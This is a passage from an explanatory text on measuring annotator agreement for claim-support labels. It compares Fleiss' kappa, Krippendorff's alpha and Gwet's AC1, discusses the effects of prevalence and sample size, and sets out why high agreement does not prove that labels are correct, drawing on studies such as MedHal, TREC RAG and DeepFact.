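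C = 2p(1 − p)

For the example table, the formula gives 43% as the share of comparisons with a coin toss, so C is 21.6% and AC1 is (0.907 − 0.216) / (1 − 0.216), or 0.88.

| Coefficient | Who guesses, and how | Agreement expected from guessing | Example table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Both annotators, on every pair, at their own rates | Depends on who cast which vote | Depends on who cast which vote |
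| Fleiss' kappa | Everyone, on every pair, at a shared rate | 78.4% | 0.57 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Everyone, by drawing from the labels actually given | 78.4% | 0.57 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Annotators toss a fair coin on some pairs only | 21.6% | 0.88 |

With two labels, chance agreement in AC1 equals chance disagreement in Fleiss' kappa, so the chance agreement figures for kappa (78.4%) and AC1 (21.6%) add up to 100%. Both coefficients are calculated by dividing the observed disagreement of 9.3% by the chance disagreement, which is 21.6% for kappa and 78.4% for AC1, and subtracting the result from 1.

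### Why kappa falls when most claims are supported

Kappa is the share of the possible agreement above guessing that the annotators achieved. If half of all labels were "supported", guessing would give 50% agreement, leaving 50 points to gain. Agreement of 90.7% would cover 40.7 of those points, for a kappa of 0.81. In the example table, guessing already gives 78.4%, and the annotators cover 12.3 of the remaining 21.6 points, for a kappa of 0.57. If 95% of labels were "supported", guessing would give 90.5%, and the same 90.7% agreement would be barely better than guessing. For the same agreement rate, AC1 rises as the labels become more lopsided, because its formula assumes that annotators rarely guess when most labels are the same.

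| Share of labels that are "supported" | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.7% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 90.7% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 87.7% (example table) | 90.7% | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 90.7% | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The table holds agreement fixed, which somewhat exaggerates the effect of prevalence on kappa. It is fairer to hold the annotators' skill fixed. If two annotators each label 95% of pairs correctly, whichever label is correct, and their mistakes are independent, their kappa is 0.81 on a sample in which half the claims are truly supported. It falls to 0.61 when 90% are supported and to 0.45 when 95% are, even though the annotators are just as accurate. A low kappa from a collection of mostly supported claims is therefore weak evidence of careless work, and comparing kappas between collections with different prevalence can be very misleading.

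Kappa does measure how well one annotator's label predicts another's, though. In the example table, if one annotator labelled a pair "unsupported", the chance that a randomly chosen colleague did too is 62%. If the first annotator chose "supported", the chance that the colleague chose "unsupported" is 5%. With two labels, Fleiss' kappa always equals the difference between these two figures, which here is 57 percentage points. The annotators agree very well on which claims are supported, but a second annotator disagrees with an "unsupported" label more than a third of the time.

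### The argument over AC1

Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. Vach and Gerke trace this criticism of kappa to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti, "High agreement but low kappa". In the most extreme case in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, two observers agree often, but always on the same label. Kappa is negative, while AC1 stays very close to the observed agreement.

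Supporters of AC1 argue that kappa wrongly assumes annotators guess on every pair. They say trained annotators choose most labels for good reasons, so it makes little sense to calculate chance agreement from those labels. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* attributes this objection to Gwet. Nahathai Wongpakaran, Gwet and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, add that chance agreement on a two-way choice should never exceed 50%, a limit that kappa's formula exceeds whenever one label is common. In their study of personality disorder diagnoses, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of cases for schizoid personality disorder. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1, and their AC1 values were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1. The second pair therefore scored lower than the third on kappa but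 higher on AC1. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, also recommend AC1, after three evaluators rated the quality of 57 clinical trials.

Vach and Gerke object that AC1 does not serve the purpose for which researchers wanted a chance correction. If two annotators label pairs at random, kappa is 0, but AC1 is 0.78 if each calls a random 90% of pairs supported, and it approaches 1 as that share rises. At the rate in the example table, random labeling would give an AC1 of 0.72, which makes the panel's 0.88 look less impressive. AC1 can be high even when agreement is as low as the annotators' label rates allow. If two annotators each choose the common label 90% of the time and never agree on the rare one, AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

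Vach and Gerke also dispute Gwet's evidence that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Gwet measured both coefficients against a true value defined within the framework that produced AC1, so AC1 was bound to come closer. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 might have a separate role, with its own scale for interpreting results, but they see the pressure on researchers to switch from kappa as an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits" of unreliable rating methods.

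In *MedHal*, Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn existing medical datasets into about 829,000 statements, each labelled factual or non-factual. Two of the paper's co-authors, both doctoral students in the medical field, judged whether the labels on 400 of these statements were correct. Their raw agreement was 86% and their AC1 was 0.83. Lamarche and colleagues chose AC1 because they expected nearly all the labels to be correct, and they conclude that agreement was high.

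One annotator accepted 345 of the 400 labels and rejected 55, while the other accepted 385 and rejected 15. Given their 86% agreement and AC1 of 0.83, they must have rejected six or seven of the same labels, which puts Cohen's kappa between 0.12 and 0.15. On average, when one annotator rejected a label, the other also rejected it at most a fifth of the time. Both accepted most of the labels but rarely agreed on which to reject. By one annotator's count about 14% of the labels were wrong, and by the other's about 4%. The rejected labels mostly involved statements that were true at one point in a patient's illness and false at another, or true in a narrow context but not in general, so the annotators may simply have differed in strictness.

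The kappa slightly understates agreement, since annotators with such different rejection rates couldn't have scored above 0.39 even if the stricter one had rejected everything the other did. But AC1 alone hides a problem that prospective users of the dataset would want to know about. The same study also shows that kappa can be undefined even when annotators agree perfectly. Both annotators accepted every label on the 100 summaries in the sample, so expected agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

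When one label dominates, AC1 is usually so close to percent agreement that it adds little. Kappa or alpha adds more, but only if the report also gives the prevalence of each label. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a low coefficient is due to careless annotators or a lopsided sample. For a panel looking for unsupported claims, agreement on each label separately is more informative than any of these coefficients. In the example table, it is 95% for "supported" and 62% for "unsupported", and a reader can understand both figures without knowing a formula.

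### The Landis and Koch scale

Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*.

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch made their scale to give consistent names to the results of a single worked example. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Both count as "fair" agreement on the scale, though the neurologists disagreed on more than half of the patients in each group.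 Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and didn't derive them from the consequences of a wrong diagnosis or from anything else.

Later authors have used different cutoffs. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, a set of teaching notes from the University of York, presents the scale alongside a 1991 version by Altman in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "good" and everything up to 0.20 is "poor". The notes point out that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment.

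These labels also depend on prevalence, because kappa does. The two equally careful annotators described earlier have "almost perfect" agreement on a balanced sample and "moderate" agreement on one where 95% of claims are supported. The label can also change with the coefficient. Agreement in the example table is "moderate" by Fleiss' kappa, but would be "almost perfect" if the same scale were applied to AC1. Wongpakaran and colleagues applied the scale to AC1, and many researchers have followed them. Vach and Gerke reject this practice because the scale was made for kappa, and a recent overview, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, rejects it for the same reason.

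A fact-checking study shows how little verbal labels for kappa, such as "substantial", reveal about whether agreement is good enough. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) reports an audit of pairs of scientific claims and evidence, built from the SciFact dataset, in which the evidence was meant to be related to the claim but too weak to settle it. Two annotators independently labelled 250 pairs as insufficient, supporting, contradicting, ambiguous or unreadable. They agreed on 236 pairs (94.4%), and kappa was 0.732, which counts as "substantial".

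For the 215 pairs that both annotators had called insufficient, the researchers also compared finer labels for the kind of insufficiency, such as whether the evidence was a near miss or only shared a broad topic with the claim. Agreement on these labels was 54.9% and kappa was 0.363, which is only "fair". The researchers needed the labels only to separate hard examples from easy ones, and 82 of the 97 disagreements did not affect that distinction, so the annotators agreed on it 93% of the time. The low kappa therefore mattered little for this purpose, but the finer labels were not reliable enough to train a classifier on or to publish how common each kind of insufficiency is.

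Conversely, a panel with "substantial" agreement may still be unfit for its purpose if that purpose depends on the rare label. The two SciFact annotators judged whether the evidence in 250 pairs was truly insufficient. For 35 pairs, at least one of them said it was not, and they disagreed about 13 of those.

### How precise an agreement figure is

Because of those 35 pairs, the SciFact kappa is also less precise than one might expect from 250 pairs. Qiu and colleagues bootstrapped a 95% confidence interval by drawing 250 pairs at random, with replacement, from the original 250, recalculating kappa, and repeating this 10,000 times. The interval runs from 0.585 to 0.854, so the agreement could be moderate, substantial or almost perfect on Landis and Koch's scale.

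Many studies measure agreement on few items, because labelling an item twice leaves annotators less time for new ones. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (Verma, Lüking and colleagues, 2026), four computational linguists looked for sentences that make claims in research papers. Of 300 sentences, 60 went to all four annotators and the other 240 to one annotator each. The researchers left out the annotator who had worked on the guidelines and calculated an alpha of 0.80 for the other three, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.92. When annotators also had to choose a predicate for each claim, such as "outperforms" or "requires", alpha was 0.46, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.66. Finding claims is a different task from judging support, but the width of these intervals is a useful guide to how precisely 60 items can measure agreement.

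If anything, it is an optimistic guide, because both labels were common in the full set, where about 38% of the sentences contained a claim. When "unsupported" is rare, a small sample contains very few pairs that test whether annotators can recognise it. The next table gives approximate 95% intervals for a panel of three whose votes fall in the same proportions as in the example table.

| Pairs that all three label | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 |
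|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 88% to 93% | 0.46 to 0.68 | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| 100 | 86% to 95% | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| 50 | 84% to 97% | 0.29 to 0.84 | 0.79 to 0.97 |

With 50 pairs, the panel would produce about three unanimous "unsupported" votes and seven split decisions, so different votes on just a couple of those pairs would change kappa a great deal. The interval runs from "fair" to "almost perfect", so a team that double-labels 50 pairs and reports a kappa of 0.57 has shown little more than that its annotators weren't guessing. With 100 pairs, the team still can't distinguish a kappa of 0.4 from one of 0.7. Before making a claim about the quality of the labels, it should either have the panel label several hundred pairs or deliberately include more pairs that are likely to be unsupported. If it includes more of these pairs, it would have to report the changed prevalence, because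 that change alone would raise kappa.

AC1's much narrower intervals aren't much of an advantage, because AC1 barely depends on whether annotators agree about the rare label, which is what a small sample leaves uncertain.

A sample large enough to estimate a proportion may be too small to measure agreement. Lamarche and colleagues chose 400 examples using a standard formula for estimating a proportion to within 5 percentage points, and assumed that this number would also be enough to measure agreement. But agreement on the rejected labels depended on the six or seven that both annotators rejected.

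Several software packages, including SPSS, have implemented a variance formula for Fleiss' kappa that isn't valid for confidence intervals. Gwet's *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* shows this and proposes a replacement. Bootstrapping works without a variance formula, as long as each pair is resampled together with all of its labels.

These intervals show how much the figure might change if the same annotators labelled different pairs. They don't account for the choice of annotators. Three other people might be stricter or read the guidelines differently, and having the original three label more pairs would not reveal that.

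### Validation by a single annotator

Sometimes only one person checks the sample, so there is no agreement rate. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested whether models accept a claim because its most prominent part is supported, even though another part is contradicted. They had a model generate 685 such claims from clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. One author checked them all by hand and kept 583.

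Liu and colleagues defend their use of a single annotator. They say that they needed only to remove bad examples for a diagnostic test, and weren't building a labelled dataset for others to reuse. The annotator judged whether each claim was clearly false given the document, and they describe a single annotator as standard practice for a well-defined yes-or-no judgment like this. The tables and charts came from computer science papers, and the annotator knew that field. The clinical trial claims had to be compared only with the text, which didn't require medical expertise. Liu and colleagues therefore expected little variation between annotators, though they accept that it would have been better to use several and report an agreement rate.

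A second opinion on every example may be a poor use of time if the author only wants to throw out obviously broken ones. But the paper's account suggests that the judgment was harder than that. Most of the 102 rejected claims were ambiguous rather than plainly wrong, and a second annotator is most likely to disagree about ambiguous claims. The annotator also saw how the model had built each claim, including which part it had corrupted. This made the errors easier to find, so the annotator may have accepted some claims as clearly false when a reader with only the source would not have. The statement that annotators would vary little is a prediction, which a colleague could have tested by labelling 100 of the claims without seeing how they were made.

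In the paper, one annotator also scored 50 samples of model reasoning to check an automatic judge, and the annotator's scores had a correlation of about 0.47 with the judge's. Without a second person's scores, nobody can tell whether the judge was poor or whether two people would have differed just as much.

A lone annotator can at least relabel some pairs after a few weeks. Researchers who study medical images do this routinely. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, for example, compares readers' first and second readings of hip and knee prosthesis scans, and also compares the readers with each other. Relabelling shows whether an annotator is consistent, but not whether anyone else would read the instructions the same way. An annotator who misunderstands a rule may make the same mistake both times.

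### What to put in an agreement report

An agreement report should begin with how the team chose the pairs, since a kappa from pairs chosen for their difficulty can't be compared with one from a random sample. It should also state how many pairs every annotator labelled, because researchers sometimes give an agreement figure from a small part of the dataset next to the size of the whole. The figures should come from the labels before any discussion, as they did in the SciFact audit. Readers also need to know who the annotators were, whether they helped write the guidelines or the paper, and whether they saw anything besides the claim and the source.

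The numbers take up little space.

| What to report | Example table |
|---|---|
| Pairs labelled by every annotator | 300 |
| Votes before discussion | 240, 27, 15 and 18 |
| Percent agreement, with its definition | 90.7% of comparisons between two annotators |
| A named coefficient with its interval | Fleiss' kappa 0.57, about 0.46 to 0.68 |
| Share of labels that are "supported" | 87.7% |
| Agreement on each label | 95% for "supported", 62% for "unsupported" |
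| Each annotator's share of "supported" labels | Not recorded |
| Agreement between each two annotators | Not recorded |

The last two rows would reveal a single strict annotator, like the one in MedHal, but the example table lacks the data to fill them in. These data are easy to publish for a small panel, because three annotators with two labels can produce only eight patterns of votes, from three "supported" votes to three "unsupported" votes. If a team publishes the number of pairs with each pattern and shows which annotator cast each vote, readers can calculate every statistic in this section.

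## Why agreement does not show that labels are correct

An agreement rate measures only how often annotators agree with one another. A team that infers from it that the labels are correct must assume several things about how annotators make mistakes, and the most important of these assumptions is often false.

### From agreement to accuracy

The argument begins with the assumption that every pair has one correct label, which isn't true of ambiguous pairs. It then assumes that each annotator gives the correct label with the same probability a, whether or not the claim is supported, and that one annotator's mistakes are independent of another's. With two labels, two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

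a² + (1 − a)²

In the example table, annotators agreed in 90.7% of comparisons. Two values of a fit that figure, 0.951 and 0.049, because annotators who were wrong 95% of the time would agree as often as annotators who were right 95% of the time. The argument therefore also has to assume that annotators do better than a coin toss. If they do, each of them is right about 95.1% of the time. The majority label is wrong only if at least two of the three make a mistake on the same pair, which has a probability of

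3a(1 − a)² + (1 − a)³

This comes to 0.7%, so the majority would be wrong on about two of the 300 pairs.

The votes cast doubt on the assumption that annotators are equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims. If they were, about 37 split decisions would have a supported majority and 5 an unsupported one, but the actual counts are 27 and 15. A better model gives annotators one accuracy for supported claims, called sensitivity, and another for unsupported claims, called specificity. The votes fit a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 79.1%, with 87.9% of the claims truly supported. The majority would still be right on 98.4% of pairs, but a team using it to find unsupported claims would miss about 11% of them.

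The votes can't test independence in the same way, because the better model has three unknowns and the table has just enough counts to determine them, with none left to check the model. The result depends heavily on this independence assumption. If each annotator is independently wrong 4.9% of the time, all three make a mistake on the same pair about once in 8,500 pairs, and the unanimous labels are almost certainly all correct. But if something about a claim misleads all three annotators, they vote 3–0 for the wrong label. Twenty-four of the 240 unanimous "supported" labels could be wrong for this reason without changing any agreement figure for the table.

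The calculation can be badly wrong when it uses agreement between one language model's answers to different wordings of the same question. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) asked models whether 640 short texts from four public datasets were consistent with their sources, using four wordings of the question. Experts also corrected the datasets' labels. The table compares each model's accuracy on the corrected labels with the accuracy calculated by applying the formula to how often the model's answers to two prompts matched.

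| Model | Agreement between prompts | Accuracy implied by the formula | Accuracy on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.3% | 92% | 83% |
| PaLM 2 | 87.7% | 93% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.7% | 83% | 55% |

The models were much less accurate than their consistency suggests, because a model tends to make the same mistake however the question is worded. This is an extreme case, since people differ from one another more than a model differs from itself. But annotators on the same panel often share a professional background, and they read the same guidelines and see the same screen, so they will make some of the same mistakes too.

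### Judging a text by its general impression

Annotators who take the same shortcut will tend to miss the same errors. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) looked for one such shortcut in the labels given to summaries. Benchmarks usually count a whole summary as unsupported if a single sentence is unsupported. Zhang and colleagues suspected that annotators instead accept a summary if most of it is supported. A panel of annotators who all judged this way would unanimously accept a three-sentence summary with one invented sentence.

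The benchmarks have only one label per summary, so the researchers used five open-weight language models to judge each sentence. They combined the sentence verdicts by taking either the minimum, which is 1 only if every sentence is supported, as the strict rule requires, or the mean, which is the share of supported sentences. If annotators followed the strict rule and the models made no mistakes, the minimum would match the human labels perfectly and the mean would match less well. A closer match for the mean therefore suggests that annotators were averaging, as long as the models make few enough mistakes. The correlations in the table are for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the five models.

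| Benchmark | Summaries | Correlation of labels with minimum | Correlation of labels with mean | Models for which the mean matched better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. On the first three benchmarks, each has a margin of error of 0.06 to 0.09, which is larger than the gap between the two columns. The gap is clear only on HaluEval, whose labels don't come from annotators. Its makers took news articles with their published summaries, assumed the summaries were faithful, and had ChatGPT write a second, deliberately false summary of each article. The published summaries sometimes contain unsupported sentences, which could explain the result without any averaging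 by people.

Some of the other labels don't reflect an overall impression either. For 300 of the summaries in AggreFact-CNN, annotators marked individual words as errors, and the benchmark's makers then applied the strict rule by calculation, failing every summary with a marked error.

Model errors can also make annotators appear to be averaging when they are following the rule, because one false alarm turns the minimum from 1 to 0 but moves the mean only a little. Zhang and colleagues calculated the error rate their test could tolerate and estimated each model's rate from sentences they labelled by hand. On AggreFact-CNN, the limit is 17.5% and the estimates are between 12% and 16%, but the upper ends of their 95% intervals are between 22% and 26%. On AggreFact-Other, two of the models matched the human labels best under a third rule, which accepts a summary if at least one of its sentences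 is supported. Annotators are very unlikely to work that way, so these models were probably rejecting too many sentences.

If the two rules correlated similarly with the labels, annotators could still have produced some of those labels by averaging. In a simulation based on DiverSumm, the two rules matched the labels equally well even when 40% of the labels came from averaging.

The manual review is more convincing. The researchers took summaries labelled "faithful" in which each of the five models had rejected at least one sentence, and reread the sentences that all five had rejected. Of these 78 sentences, 61 were unsupported. In one summary, Barcelona are six points clear, but according to the source their manager is six games away from winning the title. Some of the 61 were only leftover web text, such as a "CLICK HERE" line for football news, which an annotator might sensibly ignore.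 The review can't show whether annotators overlooked an error or noticed it and let it pass, but the label is wrong under the strict rule either way.

Each pair in the example table has only one claim, so a test within sentences resembles those pairs more closely. The researchers split about 10,000 sentences that people had labelled individually into roughly five subclaims each. The mean again matched the human labels better for every model on both datasets. All five models found an unsupported subclaim in 13.9% of the accepted sentences in one dataset and 9.8% in the other. The researchers checked ten of these sentences from each dataset and confirmed four errors in the first and five in the second. The models were therefore wrong more often than not, which undermines the correlations.

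If those 20 sentences are typical, though, about 5% of the sentences that people accepted contain an unsupported detail. One accepted sentence reports that a resolution passed with unanimous support, when the source says only that "the ayes have it". In the example table, 5% of the 267 pairs with a supported majority would be about 13 wrong labels, whereas the independence calculation predicts about two in the whole sample.

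### Asking about one detail at a time

If annotators miss details because they judge a text as a whole, a team can ask them about each detail separately. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called QASemConsistency. Software turns a sentence into short question-answer pairs, each covering one relation between an action and a person, thing or circumstance. Annotators then decide whether the source supports each answer.

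One summary in the dataset mentions an inquest into the death of a man who died of measles. According to the source, the man had measles, but an examination couldn't establish whether it was the main cause of his death. The method produces the question "Who died?" with the answer "A man", which the source supports, and a question about how he died with the answer "from measles", which it doesn't. For 27% of the actions in the dataset, the source supported some of the answers but not others.

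Three crowd annotators judged each of the 3,098 answers. Fleiss' kappa was 0.72 for news summaries, 0.78 for biographies and 0.67 for answers from search engines. In CLIFF, an earlier project, annotators highlighted unsupported words in news summaries, with a kappa of only 0.35. These kappas are only loosely comparable because the units annotated and the prevalence of errors differ. Even if they were directly comparable, a higher kappa wouldn't show that the new labels were more accurate.

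A better test uses the 74 summaries that both projects labelled. CLIFF's annotators found nothing wrong with 20 of them. The new annotators found an unsupported detail in ten of those 20, and when Cattan and colleagues reread the ten, they confirmed that seven weren't fully supported. Two could be read either way, and the new annotators were wrong about one. In one of the seven, the US suspends talks with Russia meant "to try to broker" a ceasefire in Syria, but the talks in the source were meant to sustain one.

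CLIFF's annotators had been looking for individual words, so small units alone don't explain the improvement. An annotator can skim past a phrase when highlighting, but has to consider every part of it when answering a list of questions. The new annotators also had detailed training and regular personal feedback, which probably helped.

Small units require many judgments, an average of 6.3 per sentence, and they can give the whole panel a new way to miss the same error. The software that writes the questions can leave out a relation, and then nobody on the panel checks it.

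### Seeing a verdict before judging

Annotators may also agree because they have all seen the same hint. A large study of citations shows how much a displayed verdict can matter. In 2024, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, invited research groups to submit systems that answer questions with references to web passages. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human assessors with GPT-4o on whether the first cited passage supported a sentence fully, partially or not at all.

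For 22 topics, assessors chose labels without seeing GPT-4o's, and the two matched on 56% of 6,742 pairs. For another 14 topics, assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72% of 4,165 pairs. If the two sets of topics were equally hard, seeing the label removed more than a third of the disagreements. But the two conditions used different pairs, so some of the rise may come from easier topics. A different mix of labels doesn't explain the rise, because kappa, calculated from the published counts, also increases from about 0.33 to 0.57.

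Assessors didn't copy GPT-4o's labels blindly. GPT-4o's label was "full support" and the assessor's was "no support" on 5.9% of pairs in the first condition and 6.3% in the second, so GPT-4o's label didn't seem to sway assessors when the two labels were opposite. The additional agreement came mostly from pairs that either GPT-4o or the assessor labeled "partial support".

Showing annotators a verdict can raise their agreement while lowering their accuracy. Suppose three annotators would each be right 95% of the time on their own, and they are shown a verdict that is wrong on 10% of pairs. If each adopts the verdict in 80% of the cases where they would have disagreed with it, their agreement rises from 90.5% to 95.1%. Each annotator's accuracy falls from 95% to 91%, and the majority's accuracy falls from 99.3% to 91%. A reader who applied the formula to the higher agreement rate would wrongly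 conclude that the labels had improved.

The TREC assessors may have gained from the hint, because GPT-4o was sometimes right when they weren't. To find out, Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. This person saw neither label.

| Condition in which the pair was first judged | Matched the assessor | Matched GPT-4o | Kappa with the assessor | Kappa with GPT-4o |
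|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 31% | 51% | −0.03 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o's label shown | 37% | 52% | 0.07 | 0.27 |

These kappas are close to zero because the researchers included only pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed, and left out the thousands on which they had given the same label. The low values therefore don't show that the assessors were guessing. Two annotators who each independently label 95% of claims correctly would have kappas just as low on the claims where they disagree. When they disagree on a two-way choice, exactly one of them is right, so each is right half the time. On those claims, each would have a kappa of 0 even with a judge who never made a mistake.

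In the from-scratch condition, the assessors and GPT-4o disagreed on 44% of all pairs, and the new judge rejected the assessor's label on 69% of the selected disagreements. If the same held for all disagreements, the judge would reject the assessor's label on about 30% of all pairs and GPT-4o's on about 22%, not counting any pairs where both gave the same wrong label. These estimates are rough because the researchers took 15 pairs from each topic regardless of how many disagreements it had.

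The result also depends on the new judge's standards. The new judge chose "full support" for half of the 537 pairs, while the assessors had chosen "no support" for 47% and GPT-4o had chosen "partial support" for about half. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about how strict to be. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, also tended to assign "partial support" and agreed strongly with GPT-4o, with a kappa of 0.60 on the from-scratch pairs. Because both models had the same prompt, their agreement does little to confirm GPT-4o's labels.

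Some of the assessors' labels were plainly wrong. Assessors missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes labeled a passage as full support when it offered none. One assessor accepted a sentence about Taylor Swift dating Harry Styles that the cited passage didn't support. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors were relying on what they remembered about a topic. Other people are likely to remember the same facts about a celebrity, so adding annotators wouldn't reliably correct this kind of mistake.

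### What specialists miss

To find mistakes that a whole panel shares, a team needs some pairs whose correct labels it has established independently. Nie and colleagues hid such items in ChaosNLI to remove careless annotators. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used items of this kind in *DeepFact* to measure how accurate careful experts are.

The claims came from deep research reports, which are long literature reviews written by AI agents. The specialists were PhD students who had each published at least one peer-reviewed, first-author paper in the relevant field. They wrote research questions in their own areas and chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking. They knew the researchers had hidden some tests among the claims, and their full pay depended on passing them.

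Most of the known-answer items were real sentences that the researchers had altered to introduce an error, for instance by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. Making items this way takes little work, because the researchers had to confirm only that their change was an error. The other items were narrow claims that their citations clearly supported. When the researchers later revealed the items and how they had made them, the specialists accepted 99.3% of the answers.

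Working alone, the specialists labelled 60.8% of the known-answer items correctly. Of the 143 items, 120 were altered sentences, so someone who called everything unsupported would have scored 84%. The result mainly shows that the specialists missed many errors. They caught between 53% and 73% of the altered sentences, depending on how many of the 23 supported items they labelled correctly. Their error rate on ordinary claims could be much lower than 40%, because only 27% of the ordinary claims in the test set were unsupported. An annotator who caught 53% of the unsupported claims and never rejected a supported one would label 87% of the ordinary claims correctly.

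The task was also much harder than judging entailment. The specialists had to check claims against the wider scientific literature, which could take hours for a difficult claim. An annotator with a claim and a single source has far less to read, so the 60.8% shouldn't be applied to a panel like the one in the example table. The result still shows that expertise, confidence and a financial incentive weren't enough to catch errors that people had planted.

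In three further rounds, the specialists compared their current answer with an AI agent's verdict and evidence, and changed their answer if the agent's case was stronger. The agent improved in each round, and the specialists' score rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come from having more time with the same claims.

In the first of these rounds, specialists who had been wrong accepted a correct verdict from the agent four times out of five, and specialists who had been right rejected an incorrect verdict slightly more often. But on the 11.2% of items where the specialist and the agent had both been wrong, no specialist found the right answer.

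In that round, reviewing also made the specialists' mistakes less independent of the agent's. Before the review, both were wrong almost exactly as often as they would have been if their mistakes were independent. Afterwards, agreement had risen from 56% to 81%, but the share of items both got wrong had also risen, from 11% to 14%. The specialists had become more accurate overall, but they had also adopted some of the agent's mistakes.

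Other annotators can have the same effect. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that second annotators whose expertise didn't quite match the topic often deferred to the first annotator. This raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

Known-answer items also let the team test independence directly by checking whether annotators miss the same ones. Suppose three annotators each miss three of 30 altered claims. If their misses are independent, there is only about a 3% chance that at least one claim is missed by all three. One such claim would be a reason to look for a shared cause, such as an unclear rule or a habit of skimming qualifications.

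### False alarms

Annotators can also make a collection look worse than it is. Suppose that a team asks an annotator to check existing labels, and that a share e of them are wrong. The annotator catches a share s of the wrong labels but also rejects a share f of the correct ones. The share that the annotator rejects is then

e × s + (1 − e) × f

If 1% of the labels are wrong, and the annotator rejects 95% of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones, the annotator will reject 5.9% of all labels. In a sample of 1,000, that would be nine or ten of the ten wrong labels and about 50 correct ones. The next table uses the same annotator on collections of different quality.

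| Labels that are wrong | Labels that the annotator rejects | Rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | None |
| 1% | 5.9% | 16% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 23.0% | 83% |

The annotator is 95% accurate on every collection, but most of the errors they report in a very good collection are their own mistakes. A team that knows s and f can calculate the true error rate, just as it would correct for the errors of an automatic judge.

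A team can also count a label as wrong only if two annotators reject it. If annotators make mistakes independently, this would reduce the share of correct labels counted as wrong from 5% to 0.25%. *M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) used this rule to check details that GPT-4o had extracted from fact-checking articles about misleading images. Two crowd annotators compared each detail with the article. The researchers excluded 33 of the 79 participants for failing more than five of 15 attention checks.

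By this count, the share of wrong labels ranged from 0.7% for verdicts to 13.8% for the dates that misleading captions gave for images. Geng and colleagues then used the articles to correct the whole test set themselves, and found errors in only 0.7% of its labels. They concluded that the crowd annotators had overstated the error rate.

The two-person rule works only if the annotators' false alarms are independent. For both annotators to reject almost 14% of the dates by chance, each would have had to reject more than a third of the correct ones. It seems more likely that both misunderstood the same thing, perhaps by confusing the date in the caption with the date the photo was taken.

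The researchers' own figure of 0.7% is also open to doubt. They were correcting their own dataset and started from GPT-4o's labels, which may have made them lenient, just as seeing a verdict can influence an assessor. The figure is also an average over all types of detail, so the error rate for dates could be higher.

Nahum and colleagues had experts check only the labels that a group of models had disputed. Their sample had 160 texts from each of four datasets.

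| Dataset | Labels that the models disputed | Labels that the experts found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (replies in conversations) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| MNBM (news summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Across the four datasets, the experts sided with the models on 84 of 182 disputed labels, so the original label was right in slightly more than half of the disputes. Counting every dispute as a labeling error would have more than doubled the estimated error rate.

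Checking only the disputed labels avoids wrongly flagging the others. But as in the study by Seo and colleagues, it misses errors that the models share with the original annotators, and the corrections favour the models in any later comparison. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% after the corrections, and some of that rise may come from checking only disputed labels.

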